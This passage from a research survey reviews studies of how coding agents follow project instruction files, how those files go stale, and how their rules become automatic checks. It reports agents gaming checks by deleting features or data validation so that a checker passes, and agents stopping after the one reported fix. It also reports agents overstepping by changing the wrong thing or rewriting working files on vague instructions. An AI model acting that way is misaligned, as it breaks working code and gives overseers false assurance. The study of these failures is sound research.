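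Bad luck in the runs without rules is a simpler explanation. In another of their experiments, the agent attempted the same 58 tasks three times without rules and solved 60.3%. It averaged 59.6% across the seven sets of rules.

Zhang and colleagues then removed one rule at a time from a file of 18 general rules, using 35 tasks. Removing any one of three rules lowered success by more than five points, and all three were prohibitions: do not refactor unrelated code, do not install new dependencies, and do not modify unrelated files. Removing any one of four others raised success by more than five points. Those four rules told the agent to read existing tests, follow the code style, handle edge cases and preserve backward compatibility.

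Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers to tell agents what not to do, but the pattern behind this advice is fragile. Only the rule against unrelated refactoring had a significant effect by itself, and they labeled a rule helpful or harmful on a difference of as few as two tasks. When the agent received one rule at a time, the rule against new dependencies was among the three that broke the most tasks.

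The advice concerns only passing tests. The rules in SWE-Gate show that reviewers also demand patches that handle edge cases and preserve compatibility, so a rule that slightly lowers the success rate may still lead to patches that a maintainer prefers. Zhang and colleagues also left out project-specific rules, which made up 65% of the 25,532 rules they had collected from GitHub. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether "do not store amounts as decimals" would work better than "store all amounts as whole cents".

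McMillan tested in 1,650 sessions whether the form of the file affects compliance with the `// @tracked` rule. Compliance did not differ detectably between files of 25 and 500 lines, between rules at the top and the bottom of the file, or when a second file contradicted the rule. Compliance varied much more between tasks, from 45% when the agent restructured a sidebar to 84% when it built a button.

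Compliance also tended to fall during a session. On average, the odds fell by 5.6% with each function the agent wrote. If the agent has a 70% chance of marking one function, the odds are 7 to 3. Ten functions later, they are about 1.3 to 1, or a 57% chance.

This average combines very different results. When the agent built an analytics page, compliance in the files for the page's components fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth on. When it added a login system, compliance did not decline overall. McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the data, so another experiment is needed to confirm it. The rule is also artificial. An agent might follow a rule about cents more consistently through a long session, because it would keep seeing examples in the surrounding code.

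### Writing only what an agent cannot infer

Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers not to use generated instruction files for now, and to write only necessary instructions that the README lacks, such as unusual conventions. The evidence supports much of this. Using generated files costs more without measurably improving success in documented projects, and their overviews did not help agents find code. By contrast, when a single instruction told agents to add McMillan's comment, which they could not have guessed, the share of functions containing it rose from zero to about two thirds.

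The evidence that developers should write *only* what an agent cannot infer is weaker. None of these experiments compared a full file with the same file cut down in that way. The closest test removed the overview from generated files. GPT-5.2's success then fell from 68.1% to 62.3% on CTXBench and barely changed on SWE-bench Lite, and neither difference is significant. Longer files did not reduce compliance in McMillan's experiment, and Zhang and colleagues' agent did no worse with 50 rules than with none. The main reasons to keep a file short are therefore cost and the work of keeping every line correct. That work matters because agents usually follow an outdated file even when all the existing code contradicts it, as Xu and Wu found.

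It is also hard to tell what an agent will infer. It may never open the contribution guide, as in most SWE-CC runs, or may miss a pattern that is visible only in distant code. More practically, teams can test on a few typical tasks whether agents make a particular mistake without the line and avoid it with the line. They would need thousands of runs to detect a small change in the success rate, but an effect as large as the one in McMillan's experiment would usually show up within a handful.

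## Whether instruction files in real projects are followed and accurate

Experiments on task success test a handful of instruction files. To find out what developers usually put in instruction files, *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of them for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from 1,925 repositories. Two people noted the topics covered in each of 332 sampled files, and a third settled disagreements.

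| Topic | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Running the tests | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, such as code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process, such as how to use version control | 65.1% |
| Commands to build and run the program | 63.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.7% |

The AGENTS.md files in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* held similar material: style guides, architecture notes and error-handling conventions. They had no measurable effect on task success. The low figure for security matters mostly for project-specific rules. An agent may know good security practice in general, but it can't guess that every data export must go through `withAuditLog()`, as in Dillon and Varanasi's application.

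Instruction files that cover architecture mostly describe it and seldom set rules for it. In a larger collection of instruction files, Ghimire and Damian found 41,090 mentions of folders and files but only 357 sentences about which part of a program may import which, although their keyword search will have missed some of these sentences.

The figure that 74% of directives give no reason comes from a census by Zarzycki (2026), *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*. Only 10.8% of the repositories with instruction files cited an incident or other evidence for any of their directives. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements were rules and 29.8% were descriptions. The rest were mostly commands and pointers to other documents. Language models sorted the statements. When Zarzycki sorted 60 of them by hand, he agreed with the models on what was a rule and what was a description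 in 82–83% of cases, but on the topic in only 43–50%. The mix of rules and descriptions is therefore better established than any model-based ranking of topics.

### From 14,902 instructions to 2,053

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checks whether agents follow such instructions in everyday work. The study used 621 versions of instruction files from the collection by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, and 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 repositories while those versions were in use. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, but most could not be tested.

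| Condition | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| The model extracted the instruction | 14,902 |
| The file states it directly | 10,324 |
| It prescribes a concrete action | 8,726 |
| The changed files would show whether the agent complied | 6,552 |
| A script that checks it passed the quality tests | 4,123 |
| At least one of the agents' commits touched the right type of file | 2,053 |

"Run the linter before committing" is a clear instruction, but it fails the fourth condition because the committed files don't show whether the agent ran the linter, a program that checks code for style and simple errors. Most instructions about building and running the program were excluded at this step. The model also accepted too many instructions. In a sample that a person checked, only 27.7% of the instructions met the first four conditions, compared with 44.0% by the model's count.

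For each of the 6,552 instructions, another model wrote ten scripts and ten test cases. Each test case was a pair of invented commits, one that complied with the instruction and one that didn't. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it passed at least two test cases and a second script agreed with it on most of the cases it passed. They then ran the accepted scripts on the agents' real commits.

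An instruction's compliance rate is the share of applicable commits in which the agent followed it. The mean over all 2,053 instructions was 59.8%, but few instructions were near the mean. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the remaining 8.3% in only some of the applicable commits.

Small samples explain part of this split. The median instruction had three applicable commits, and 540 instructions had only one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. If agents had followed each instruction at random 60% of the time, fewer than 9% of these instructions would have been at an extreme.

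### What the scripts measured

Voria and colleagues conclude that an instruction's effect is closer to all-or-nothing than gradual, but their way of measuring it could produce much of the same pattern. One of them checked 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) measured their instruction correctly.

The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. Suppose the online shop's file contained the line "End the names of money columns with the unit, as in `price_cents`". A script with this mistake would accept only `price_cents` and reject a correct name like `balance_cents`. It would reject correct names in nearly every commit, so the results would wrongly show that agents never follow the instruction.

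Other scripts err in the opposite direction. Of the accepted scripts, 62.3% report compliance when they find nothing relevant to check. Voria and colleagues therefore left out commits that touched no file of the right type, but a commit can touch a Python file that has nothing to do with money, and these scripts would count it as compliant. Requiring more commits per instruction doesn't remove the problem, because a faulty script tends to return the same result every time.

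The scripts also compare whole files rather than just the lines the agent changed, so violations that were already in a file can count against an agent that edited one unrelated line. Nobody observed the same agents without the instructions, and they would probably have complied with some of them anyway. In SWE-CC, agents complied with more than half of the applicable rules although they had rarely seen those rules. The 59.8% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

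The differences between categories are less certain still.

| Category | Instructions tested | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Of these differences, only the one between implementation details and testing remains significant when the comparison is limited to instructions with at least three or at least five applicable commits. Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often. In the full sample, they followed instructions about development process significantly less often than those in three other categories, but only 14 of the development process instructions had at least three applicable commits and only seven had at least five, so the difference may be real but the data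 too sparse to confirm it. Architecture did not differ significantly from any other category even in the full sample, so the 38.2% does not show that agents are especially bad at following architectural instructions.

Copilot followed its instructions more often (66.0%) than Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%). Its lead over Claude Code also holds under the stricter checks, but its lead over Codex does not. Each agent had its own instruction files, and Voria and colleagues did not adjust for what those files required, so Copilot may have had easier instructions. The files and commits come from collections first published in 2025, so many of the agents were probably older than those in more recent experiments.

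### Paths that no longer exist

Ghimire and Damian checked the accuracy of two kinds of statements about architecture in 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. One kind, the path claim, names a folder or file, as in "API handlers live in `src/server/routes/`".

A program could not find the path for 5.3% of the 41,090 claims. Many of these were not errors, because the text gave a made-up example or named a file that appears only when someone builds the project. Of 180 missing paths checked by hand, 42% were real errors, which puts the true error rate at about 2.2%. The same projects' README files, which are written for people, had a similar rate of about 3.5%.

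Ghimire and Damian also traced 44,732 path claims that were correct when someone added them. Over a median of 1.7 months, 2.6% became wrong because the path disappeared. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of these, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The others had been wrong for a median of 59 days when observation ended. The study was too short to show how many claims go wrong after a year or two.

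Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, report a figure that seems much worse. In 23.0% of 356 repositories, the instruction file named at least one function, file or other code element that had existed when the project first added the instruction file but had since vanished from the code. One project's file still referred to a function called `runDAGs` that no longer existed.

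The two results are compatible because Treude and Baltes count repositories, while Ghimire and Damian count claims. Treude and Baltes flagged only 230 of the 18,048 references they verified (1.27%) as stale, and the median affected repository had one. When they inspected 50 of the flagged references by hand, 32 were actually stale, but their method also misses references that someone added to the file later. In both studies, nearly all references were correct, but a file with dozens of references can easily contain one that isn't.

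A wrong path is also among the less harmful errors because, as Mehtiyev and colleagues observed, an agent that finds nothing there usually searches elsewhere. An outdated convention can do more damage. Xu and Wu describe a case at Supabase, which makes a database platform. For 13 days after its developers moved their dashboard to version 19 of the React library, an instruction file for agents still listed the version as React 18 and included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns.

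How often developers revise these files seems to vary. In Zarzycki's census of popular open-source projects, 81.8% of the instruction sets had changed since their creation. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed after the first commit. If that is typical of companies, error rates measured in open-source projects may understate those in companies. Of 100 later edits that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined, 66 added instructions and only 19 removed any, so even a revised file may still contain outdated instructions.

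### Rules that the code already broke

The second kind of statement is the dependency rule, which restricts what one part of a program may import. An import is a line of code that makes another module or an outside library available in a file. In 115 projects, Ghimire and Damian found 184 dependency rules that a program could check. About two thirds concern the project's own modules ("the core layer cannot import api, cli or utils"), and the rest concern outside libraries.

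The program read the import statements in each project, and Ghimire reviewed every apparent violation. The code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The true share is probably higher, because the program missed violations of five out of 40 rules that it had found intact. It flagged only four rules that the code followed at first and broke later.

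In 26 of the 33 cases, every offending import was older than the project's first instruction file, so those rules had not gone out of date. Ghimire and Damian think the teams were often writing down the architecture they wanted, especially when they were moving away from a library. One project's file forbids importing MUI, a library of interface components, and includes a note that the team is actively removing it. The project had 132 MUI imports when the rule was written and 74 at the end of the study.

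Another project, written in Go, forbids business code from importing `encoding/json`, Go's standard package for reading and writing JSON. There were 107 such imports when the rule was written and 107 at the end.

Suppose an agent has to add a feature for reading JSON data to this project. Its instructions forbid the package, but every search for similar code turns up files that use it. The 107 imports might be permitted exceptions, the remains of a stalled migration, or a sign that the team has given up on the rule. Ghimire and Damian expect that a new colleague who noticed this would ask someone. An agent that doesn't ask could avoid the package in its own code, use it as the existing files do, or start rewriting those files. It can't tell from the rule and the code alone which of these the team would want.

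### Did agents break more rules?

Ghimire and Damian then looked at 7,480 commits made after the rules were written that changed files covered by a rule. Of these, 1,728 had a visible sign of an agent, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. They grouped the commits by whether they had such a sign, and counted a commit as a violation only if it added a new forbidden import.

| Commits | Number | Added a violation | Share |
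|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted | 1,728 | 5 | 0.29% |
| Other | 5,752 | 9 | 0.16% |

The violation rate is about 1.8 times as high for agent-assisted commits as for other commits, but this is based on 14 violations. Comparing the two groups within each project, Ghimire and Damian estimate that the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high with an agent. The 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2, so agents might break rules slightly less often than people or ten times as often. They estimate that detecting a 1.8-fold difference would take about 54,000 commits. Some agents leave no trace in a commit, so some of their work is counted in the other group, which makes the groups look more alike.

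The five violations in 1,728 commits and the 38.2% compliance that Voria and colleagues measured for architecture are hard to compare because the two studies count different things. Ghimire and Damian include every commit that touches a file, and most of those commits give the agent no reason to import anything forbidden. Voria and colleagues judge the whole file after the commit, so an agent that edits one of the 107 Go files could fail their check because of an import that was there before the rule. Their architecture category may also include instructions to do something, which an agent breaks by not doing it. Neither figure shows how often an agent breaks a rule when the task gives it a reason to.

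### When the file and the code disagree

Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated instruction files is the closest evidence on what agents do in such a conflict. It covered 16 kinds of choice, such as whether to report progress with `print` or through a logging system. For 14 of them, both Claude Code and Codex mostly followed the file rather than the code.

On the other two, money and configuration, Claude Code departed from the file more often than not. Xu and Wu don't explain this. One possibility is that a second unit of money makes a program calculate wrong amounts, whereas a second way of reporting progress is only untidy. According to Xu and Wu, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* included almost the same conflict as the online shop, but with the opposite result. The code stored whole cents, but the agents used floating-point numbers (the computer's usual form of decimal fractions), as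 an outdated rule required. Those experiments used other models, which may account for the difference.

The sentence Xu and Wu used to get agents to prefer the existing code belongs in the user's own instruction file. It also includes a request to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. Agents given this sentence reported conflicts in all 160 runs, whereas Codex had mentioned a conflict in only two of 80 runs without it. The reports give the team a list of lines to correct.

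The sentence works well in these projects because whenever the file and the code disagreed, the code was right and the file was out of date. In the Go project, it would probably lead the agent to add a 108th import of `encoding/json`. An outdated rule and a rule for future code look the same to the agent, since both conflict with the existing code. The agent should follow the code if the rule is outdated, but follow the file if the rule is for future code.

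If code that conflicts with a rule is older than the rule, as in most of the cases that Ghimire and Damian confirmed, the rule probably describes a goal. If the code changed after the rule was written, the rule is more likely to be out of date. An agent with access to the project's history could compare the dates, though none of these studies tested this. The comparison would sometimes fail, for instance when someone had reworded an old line and so given it a new date.

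### Marking facts and targets

It would be more reliable for a rule's writers to state which kind it is. Ghimire and Damian recommend that a rule about the future name the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. The MUI rule does part of this in a few words.

Xu and Wu separate descriptions of the code from rules for the agent. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, which an agent can check against the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule about the agent's work, so no existing code can contradict it. The wording of a line often doesn't show which kind it is. "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command, but it may only describe the code as it was when someone wrote the line.

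Combining the two proposals, the online shop's file could contain these entries:

> Current fact: The database stores amounts of money as whole cents, except in the `old_reports` table, which uses dollars. If you find other differences, follow the code and report them.
>
> Target: New code charges cards through the `payments` module. Files in `checkout/legacy` still contact the card processor directly. Do not copy them, and change them only if the task is to migrate them.

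If an agent following the first entry found the gift-card table's balance of 25.00, it would treat the number as dollars, unlike the developer in the original example, and tell someone about it. The second entry keeps the agent from copying old code just because there is a lot of it. It also tells the agent not to rewrite working files, which Codex did in a quarter of Xu and Wu's runs without the extra sentence.

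Nobody seems to have tested whether agents respect such labels. The approach also depends on the author knowing about the exceptions. For most of the rules that Ghimire and Damian found broken, the author could have found the exceptions by searching the code on the day they wrote the rule.

The list of exceptions can go out of date. A line stating that 132 files still import MUI would soon have been wrong, so it is safer to name a folder than give a number. Once a migration is finished, someone has to rewrite the target as a description of the current code. Ghimire and Damian suggest enforcing important rules with a linter, which can track the known exceptions and reject new ones.

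## Turning written rules into automatic checks

Linters come with rules that apply to any project, so they miss most violations of a team's own rules. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in small changes to ten open-source projects. Most of them broke a rule specific to the project, such as which layer of the program may import which. Nine free analysis tools with their standard settings found eight of the 31.

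A team can add its own rules to a linter, but someone has to program each one. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which language models program the checks for a whole instruction file.

### From a sentence to an error message

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, has an instruction file that tells agents to put parentheses around the parameters of an arrow function only when necessary. An arrow function is a short way to write a function in TypeScript, such as `x => x + x`. ContextCov turns the sentence into a check as follows:

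1. A program splits the file into single statements and keeps the headings above each one. A model then rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests.
2. A model decides which of four kinds of check suits the rule.
3. Claude Code writes the check as a short Python program, tries it on the project, and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. Developers can read and edit the result.
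4. An agent writes `(event) => {...}`. The check finds a single parameter in parentheses and reports the file, the line, the rule and a suggested correction, `event => {...}`. The agent can fix the line before it commits the change.

The words "when necessary" matter because TypeScript requires parentheses around a parameter that has a type, as in `(event: MouseEvent) => {...}`. A check that only counted parameters would flag these parentheses, and the agent would break working code by removing them.

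| Kind of check | What it examines | Example from VS Code |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Commands, before they run | Never use `npm run compile` |
| Source | The structure of the code in a file | No needless parentheses |
| Architecture, judged by a program | Folders and imports | Files in `workbench/` belong in one of four subfolders |
| Architecture, judged by a model | The meaning of a change | Do not use another component's storage keys |

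To enforce process rules, ContextCov puts a small program named `npm` where the computer finds it before the real `npm`. This program either blocks the command and prints the rule, or passes the command to the real `npm`. The model's judgements about architecture produce only warnings because they are less certain.

### 788 checks in 12 projects

The VS Code cases are illustrations. Sharma evaluated ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from 12 Python projects. A model wrote an instruction file for each project from its contributor documentation and configuration files, and ContextCov compiled the instruction files into 788 checks.

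The checks reported 5,435 violations in the projects' existing code. People examined 384 of them and judged 82.8% to be real, so about one in six was a false alarm. The 82.8% figure doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed.

An agent running GPT-5.2 then attempted every task in three conditions. In two of them, it got up to five rounds of feedback, either from the checks or from a model that compared its patch with the instruction file.

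| Condition | Patches without a violation | Tasks solved | Average time spent on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | None |
| File and a model's criticism | 50.3% | 52.3% | 134 seconds |
| File and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% | 28 seconds |

The 88.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the checks that gave the agent feedback also scored its patches. It shows that an agent can usually satisfy a check once it sees the error message. When the criticising model reviewed the final patches, it flagged no problems in 30.1% of those made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the file alone. Sharma attributes the small difference to the model and the checks flagging different problems. That may be right, but the improvement still has no independent confirmation.

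The 50.3% figure is also doubtful. For the patches made with a model's criticism, the paper reports identical results from the checks and from the criticising model, including the same average number of violations. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree that closely, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

The gain in solved tasks was measured with the benchmark's own tests, so this objection doesn't apply to it. With ContextCov, the agent solved 13 more tasks than with the file alone (p = 0.031, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Extra rounds of work can't easily explain this, since the model's criticism also gave the agent extra rounds and brought no gain.

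A smaller experiment scored compliance more independently. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections that users had given to coding agents, such as a request to clean up temporary files, and tested six models on 19 new tasks with 29 hand-annotated preferences. Agents followed 31.6% of these preferences without rules, 55.0% with the rules as text, and 70.1% when the system also checked their work against the rules.

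### Satisfying the check without respecting the design

Wynter measured how agents handle reported violations. Claude Code, run with three different models, either reviewed a change against the project's conventions itself or received a commercial checker's list of violations, which gave the location and goal of each repair. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the new feature.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with the checker's report |
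|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Wynter's company sells the checker. The agents working alone also had to discover most of the rules themselves, so the gain comes from both knowing the rules and knowing where the code breaks them.

Some agents removed a violation by deleting the feature that contained it. The checker normally reports deleted files as well as rule violations. When Wynter turned off the reporting of deleted files, Sonnet removed the feature in 29 of 125 runs, compared with two when it was on. Even the full checker missed subtler deletions. In two Python changes, a module that defines data formats was importing code from a layer it should not depend on. Some agents removed both the import and the data validation that needed it, which satisfied the rule without deleting the file.

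The online shop could have a similar problem. Suppose a check requires every money column to hold whole numbers. It rejects the gift card's balance of 25.00, so the agent changes the column's type and stores 25. The check passes, but the developer's report still counts a 25-dollar card as 25 cents. A test that buys a 25-dollar card and checks that the database stores 2500 would catch this mistake.

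An agent may also treat the checker's report as complete. In one of Wynter's changes, four calls to a function lacked a newly required argument, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Without the checker, it fixed the problem completely every time.

### What gets lost in translation

The shop's check tests for whole numbers but doesn't include the reason for storing cents. A person who knew the reason would see that storing 25 is just as wrong as storing 25.00. They also wouldn't apply the rule to exchange rates, though the check might.

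A check can also turn an example or a description into a requirement, as some of the scripts in Voria and colleagues' study did. VS Code's instruction file describes the `workbench/` folder by listing four of its subfolders. ContextCov's check rejects any file in `workbench/` that is outside those four. Yet in one of Sharma's own scenarios, an agent puts a new function in `workbench/common/` because the code that calls it is already there. That folder is not one of the four, so the check would reject both the new function and the code that calls it.

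ContextCov deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For instance, it turns "Use pnpm" into a check that blocks three competing tools throughout the project. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false alarm, while a missed violation stays hidden. This is reasonable if a developer is watching, but an agent working alone might rewrite good code to satisfy a mistaken check.

TellOnce is more cautious about putting a check into use. A model writes examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a second model labels them without seeing the intended answers. The check is used only if the labels agree and it gives the right result on every example. Otherwise, a clear rule remains as text for the agent to read, and an ambiguous one stays inactive. The system is not allowed to simplify a rule to make it easier to check.

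Writing a faithful check can be hard even with a good example. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the fixes for known security flaws and asked them to write checks to find such flaws. On average, 73.7% of the checks distinguished the flawed code from the fixed code, but only 32.3% passed the full evaluation, which also covered false alarms and whether the check captured the real cause. The best combination of agent and model reached 45.3% on the full evaluation. In one failure, the agent planned to analyse locks and the order of execution, then wrote a simple pattern search that ignored both. A ban on an import is much easier to express than most security flaws, so checks for design rules should often turn out better.

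Many design judgements can't be turned into automatic checks. Mehrpour and LaToza (2023), in *Can static analysis tools find more defects?*, examined 1,323 defects that reviewers had pointed out and concluded that analysis tools could in principle detect 76% of them. That is an upper limit, since it includes analyses that no current tool can perform and assumes that someone has written the right rule. For example, when one reviewer wanted a method moved to a file of utilities, Mehrpour and LaToza turned this into a general rule that any method using only its arguments and other utility methods belongs in a utility class. The reviewer might well reject that rule for another method. The other 24% of defects need human judgement, for instance about whether a name describes a constant accurately.

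Rules that allow exceptions are hard for the same reason. For SWE-CC, Dang and colleagues deliberately wrote no checkers for 166 rules that projects only recommend.

### Putting the reason in the error message

A check's logic can leave out the reason for a rule, while its error message still gives that reason to the agent. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that had Codex write a product of about a million lines, including the linters. The linters enforce naming conventions, structured logging, file size limits, and the order in which layers may depend on one another. Their error messages include repair instructions. When a written rule proves insufficient, the team turns it into code.

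The shop's check could print this message:

> `gift_cards.balance` is a decimal column. We store amounts of money as whole cents (25 dollars is 2500) because other code adds them up without converting. This decision is recorded in `docs/decisions/0007.md`. If this column does not hold money, you can ask for an exception.

The message reaches even an agent that never opened the decision record, and it makes the wrong repair less likely because it specifies what to store. But the agent sees it only if the check fails, so an agent that stores 25 in a whole-number column from the start gets neither the message nor the link. None of these experiments compared error messages with and without reasons.

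### When a model judges the code

A model can read the decision record itself, so nobody has to reduce the decision to a pattern. Su and colleagues tested this on 980 records from 109 projects. One model extracted 1,317 decisions with a status such as "accepted" or "proposed". For each decision, a search retrieved the five most similar pieces of code, and the model judged whether the project followed or violated the decision, or whether there was too little code to tell. Three other models reviewed the answers.

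People then checked 305 of the decisions. The four models were right in 83% to 91% of cases. The published rates for the best one, Marco-o1, are detailed enough to reconstruct its answers:

| People's verdict | Model: followed | Model: violated | Model: cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed (179) | 179 | 0 | 0 |
| Violated (65) | 5 | 57 | 3 |
| Cannot tell from the code (61) | 15 | 4 | 42 |

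The model was right in 236 of 244 cases (97%) when the code could settle the question, but in only 42 of 61 (69%) when it could not, for example because the decision concerned cost or the organisation's procedures. Most of the errors in this second group would falsely reassure a team that relied on the model, because its output indicated that the project followed a decision when the code contained no evidence of this.

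Su and colleagues also sorted 92 decisions that the models had misjudged. Decisions about infrastructure and deployment made up 42% of them, and broadly worded principles 26%. The paper doesn't report how common each kind of decision was, so these shares can't be read as error rates. Some of the deployment errors may have been avoidable, because the search covered files in common programming languages and may have left out the configuration files that describe a deployment.

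The accuracy figures are also limited because the people who checked the answers worked from the same input as the models. The models had instructions to report a violation if the retrieved code showed no trace of the decision. If the relevant code was outside the five places retrieved, both the models and the checkers could report a violation that didn't exist. Current models can search a whole project, which should reduce this problem.

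### Choosing between programs, models and people

*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) recommends running deterministic checks on every change. These checks take milliseconds to seconds and always give the same answer for the same code. Reviews by a model are slower, cost more and can vary between runs, so the article reserves them for questions of meaning and advises against running the expensive ones on every commit. Deterministic checks aren't necessarily more accurate, since a badly written one is wrong every time. When one is wrong, though, a developer can find the faulty line and correct it once, which is much harder with a model's judgement.

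| Assumption | Who or what can check it | What may go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout code must not import the reports code | A program that reads the imports | Code copied from the reports module |
| Names of money columns end in `_cents` | A program that reads the names | Dollars stored in `balance_cents` |
| Every data export uses `withAuditLog()` | A program that looks for exports without the wrapper | An export written in an unfamiliar way |
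| New code reuses existing functions | A model that can search the project | A similar function under an unexpected name |
| The finance department reconciles accounts every night | Someone who knows the procedure | A change that nobody reported |
| Some duplicated code is acceptable | A reviewer who knows the team's standards | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

Imports, names and required wrappers suit deterministic checks because violations are recognisable in the code. Even then, a team should try a new check on code it knows to be correct before letting the check block an agent. ContextCov's check on `workbench/` would have failed that trial immediately.

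## Making the agent's own design decisions visible to people

Automatic checks enforce decisions a team has already made. But a request rarely settles everything, so an agent also makes some decisions itself, and the team may never hear of them. Nobody told the agent to store a gift card's balance in dollars, and the team would not have learned of that choice from a final message saying that gift cards now work.

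*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when an instruction leaves something out. Its 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project or undoing a release, are more about running software than designing it. Each task has 32 wordings, ranging from ones that name the exact object to ones that say something like "the old one" when several objects would fit. The agents did not need permission for individual commands.

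Agents changed the wrong thing or too much in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, depending on the agent and model. The abstract's higher figure, 55.8–67.8%, counts only the runs in which the agent acted. When agents acted on an instruction that named the object exactly, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references. They acted almost as often when the potential damage was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%). Several of the models were small, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so flagship models may guess less.

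A questionable design choice can stay hidden in working code, whereas someone will probably notice a missing branch. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, point out that a developer who asks for "a todo app with auth" gets a database, a login system and a deployment method together, with no record of why they were chosen. To illustrate this, they had Claude Code build a customer service chatbot from three prompts. A prompt for answers from a list of common questions produced 141 lines of code. A prompt for answers in a fixed, validated format produced 472 lines, including code that retries failed calls. A prompt for a chatbot that could look up accounts and hand over to a person produced 827 lines and a database.

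Konrad and colleagues do not present this as proof. The longer programs are unsurprising, because the prompts asked for different capabilities. The retries and the database are more interesting, because no prompt mentioned them and somebody has to maintain them. One practitioner in the discussion led by van Heesch and colleagues limits such choices by personally writing the first one or two features, to give the agent code to imitate.

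Another approach is to have the model list its assumptions as it writes the code. In *AssumptionMiner* (2026), each entry in the list names the alternatives and the code that depends on the assumption. The paper counts something as an implicit assumption if the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and another choice would also satisfy the request but make the code behave differently for some input. The third condition excludes trivia such as variable names. It might also exclude the gift-card mistake, because customers see the same balance whether the database holds 25.00 or 2500.

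### Negotiating decisions in Aporia

Aporia, the research tool that asks design questions before an agent writes code, keeps each answer as an entry the programmer can edit. Kasibatla and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional programmer, Nikos, who is building a website for managing academic conferences. Any logged-in user can see everything about every paper, and he wants to restrict that access.

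1. Nikos types his goal into a panel in his code editor. An agent reads the project and writes yes/no questions, which appear five at a time.
2. He opens the question "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" and sees an argument for each answer, with links to the relevant code.
3. The question reminds him that he wants a double-blind process, in which reviewers do not know the authors either. He clicks "yes" and adds this as a comment.
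4. His answer appears in a list called the Decision Bank, where he can change or withdraw it. He also adds a decision that Aporia did not ask about: administrators can always see everything.
5. A second agent writes a group of tests for each decision, with a one-line summary above each test. In one test, a reviewer assigned to papers 2 and 3 requests paper 3 and gets it.
6. Nikos tells Aporia to implement the plan. A third agent writes the code and runs the tests. Nikos then tries out the website, using the Decision Bank as a checklist.

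A conventional agent would have shown Nikos a long written plan, which might have stated somewhere that authors cannot see who reviewed their papers. This is reasonable, so Nikos would probably have approved the plan without noticing that reviewers could still see the authors' names. Aporia's question did not mention this either, but it made him stop and think about anonymity.

### What programmers believed about their code

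Kasibatla and colleagues tested Aporia with 14 programmers, six professionals and eight students. Each did two open-ended tasks on the conference website, one with Aporia and one with Claude Code, and had 25 minutes per task. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers varied the order. Afterwards, participants described the rules their version of the website enforced, without looking at the code or the website, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code. One participant wrote that users unconnected with a paper could see nothing, but the code let them open the PDF.

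| Measure, average per participant | Aporia | Claude Code | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules described | 10.9 | 10.4 | No |
| Share of described rules that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% | Yes |
| Rules in the code that the participant did not describe | 1.7 | 2.6 | No |

Participants therefore had about one false belief for every two tasks with Aporia, and more than one per task with Claude Code. Kasibatla and colleagues estimate a 79% reduction, using a statistical model that accounts for the task and the order. The average in the table is only 61% lower with Aporia. With 14 people, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the model's 95% interval runs from 45% to 92%.

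Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia and did not report a higher workload. Every answer to a yes/no question counted as a decision, however, so the increase is less impressive than it sounds. The study did not measure whether the decisions were important or whether the websites were better. It also tested the questions, the list and the tests together, so the effect of each is unknown.

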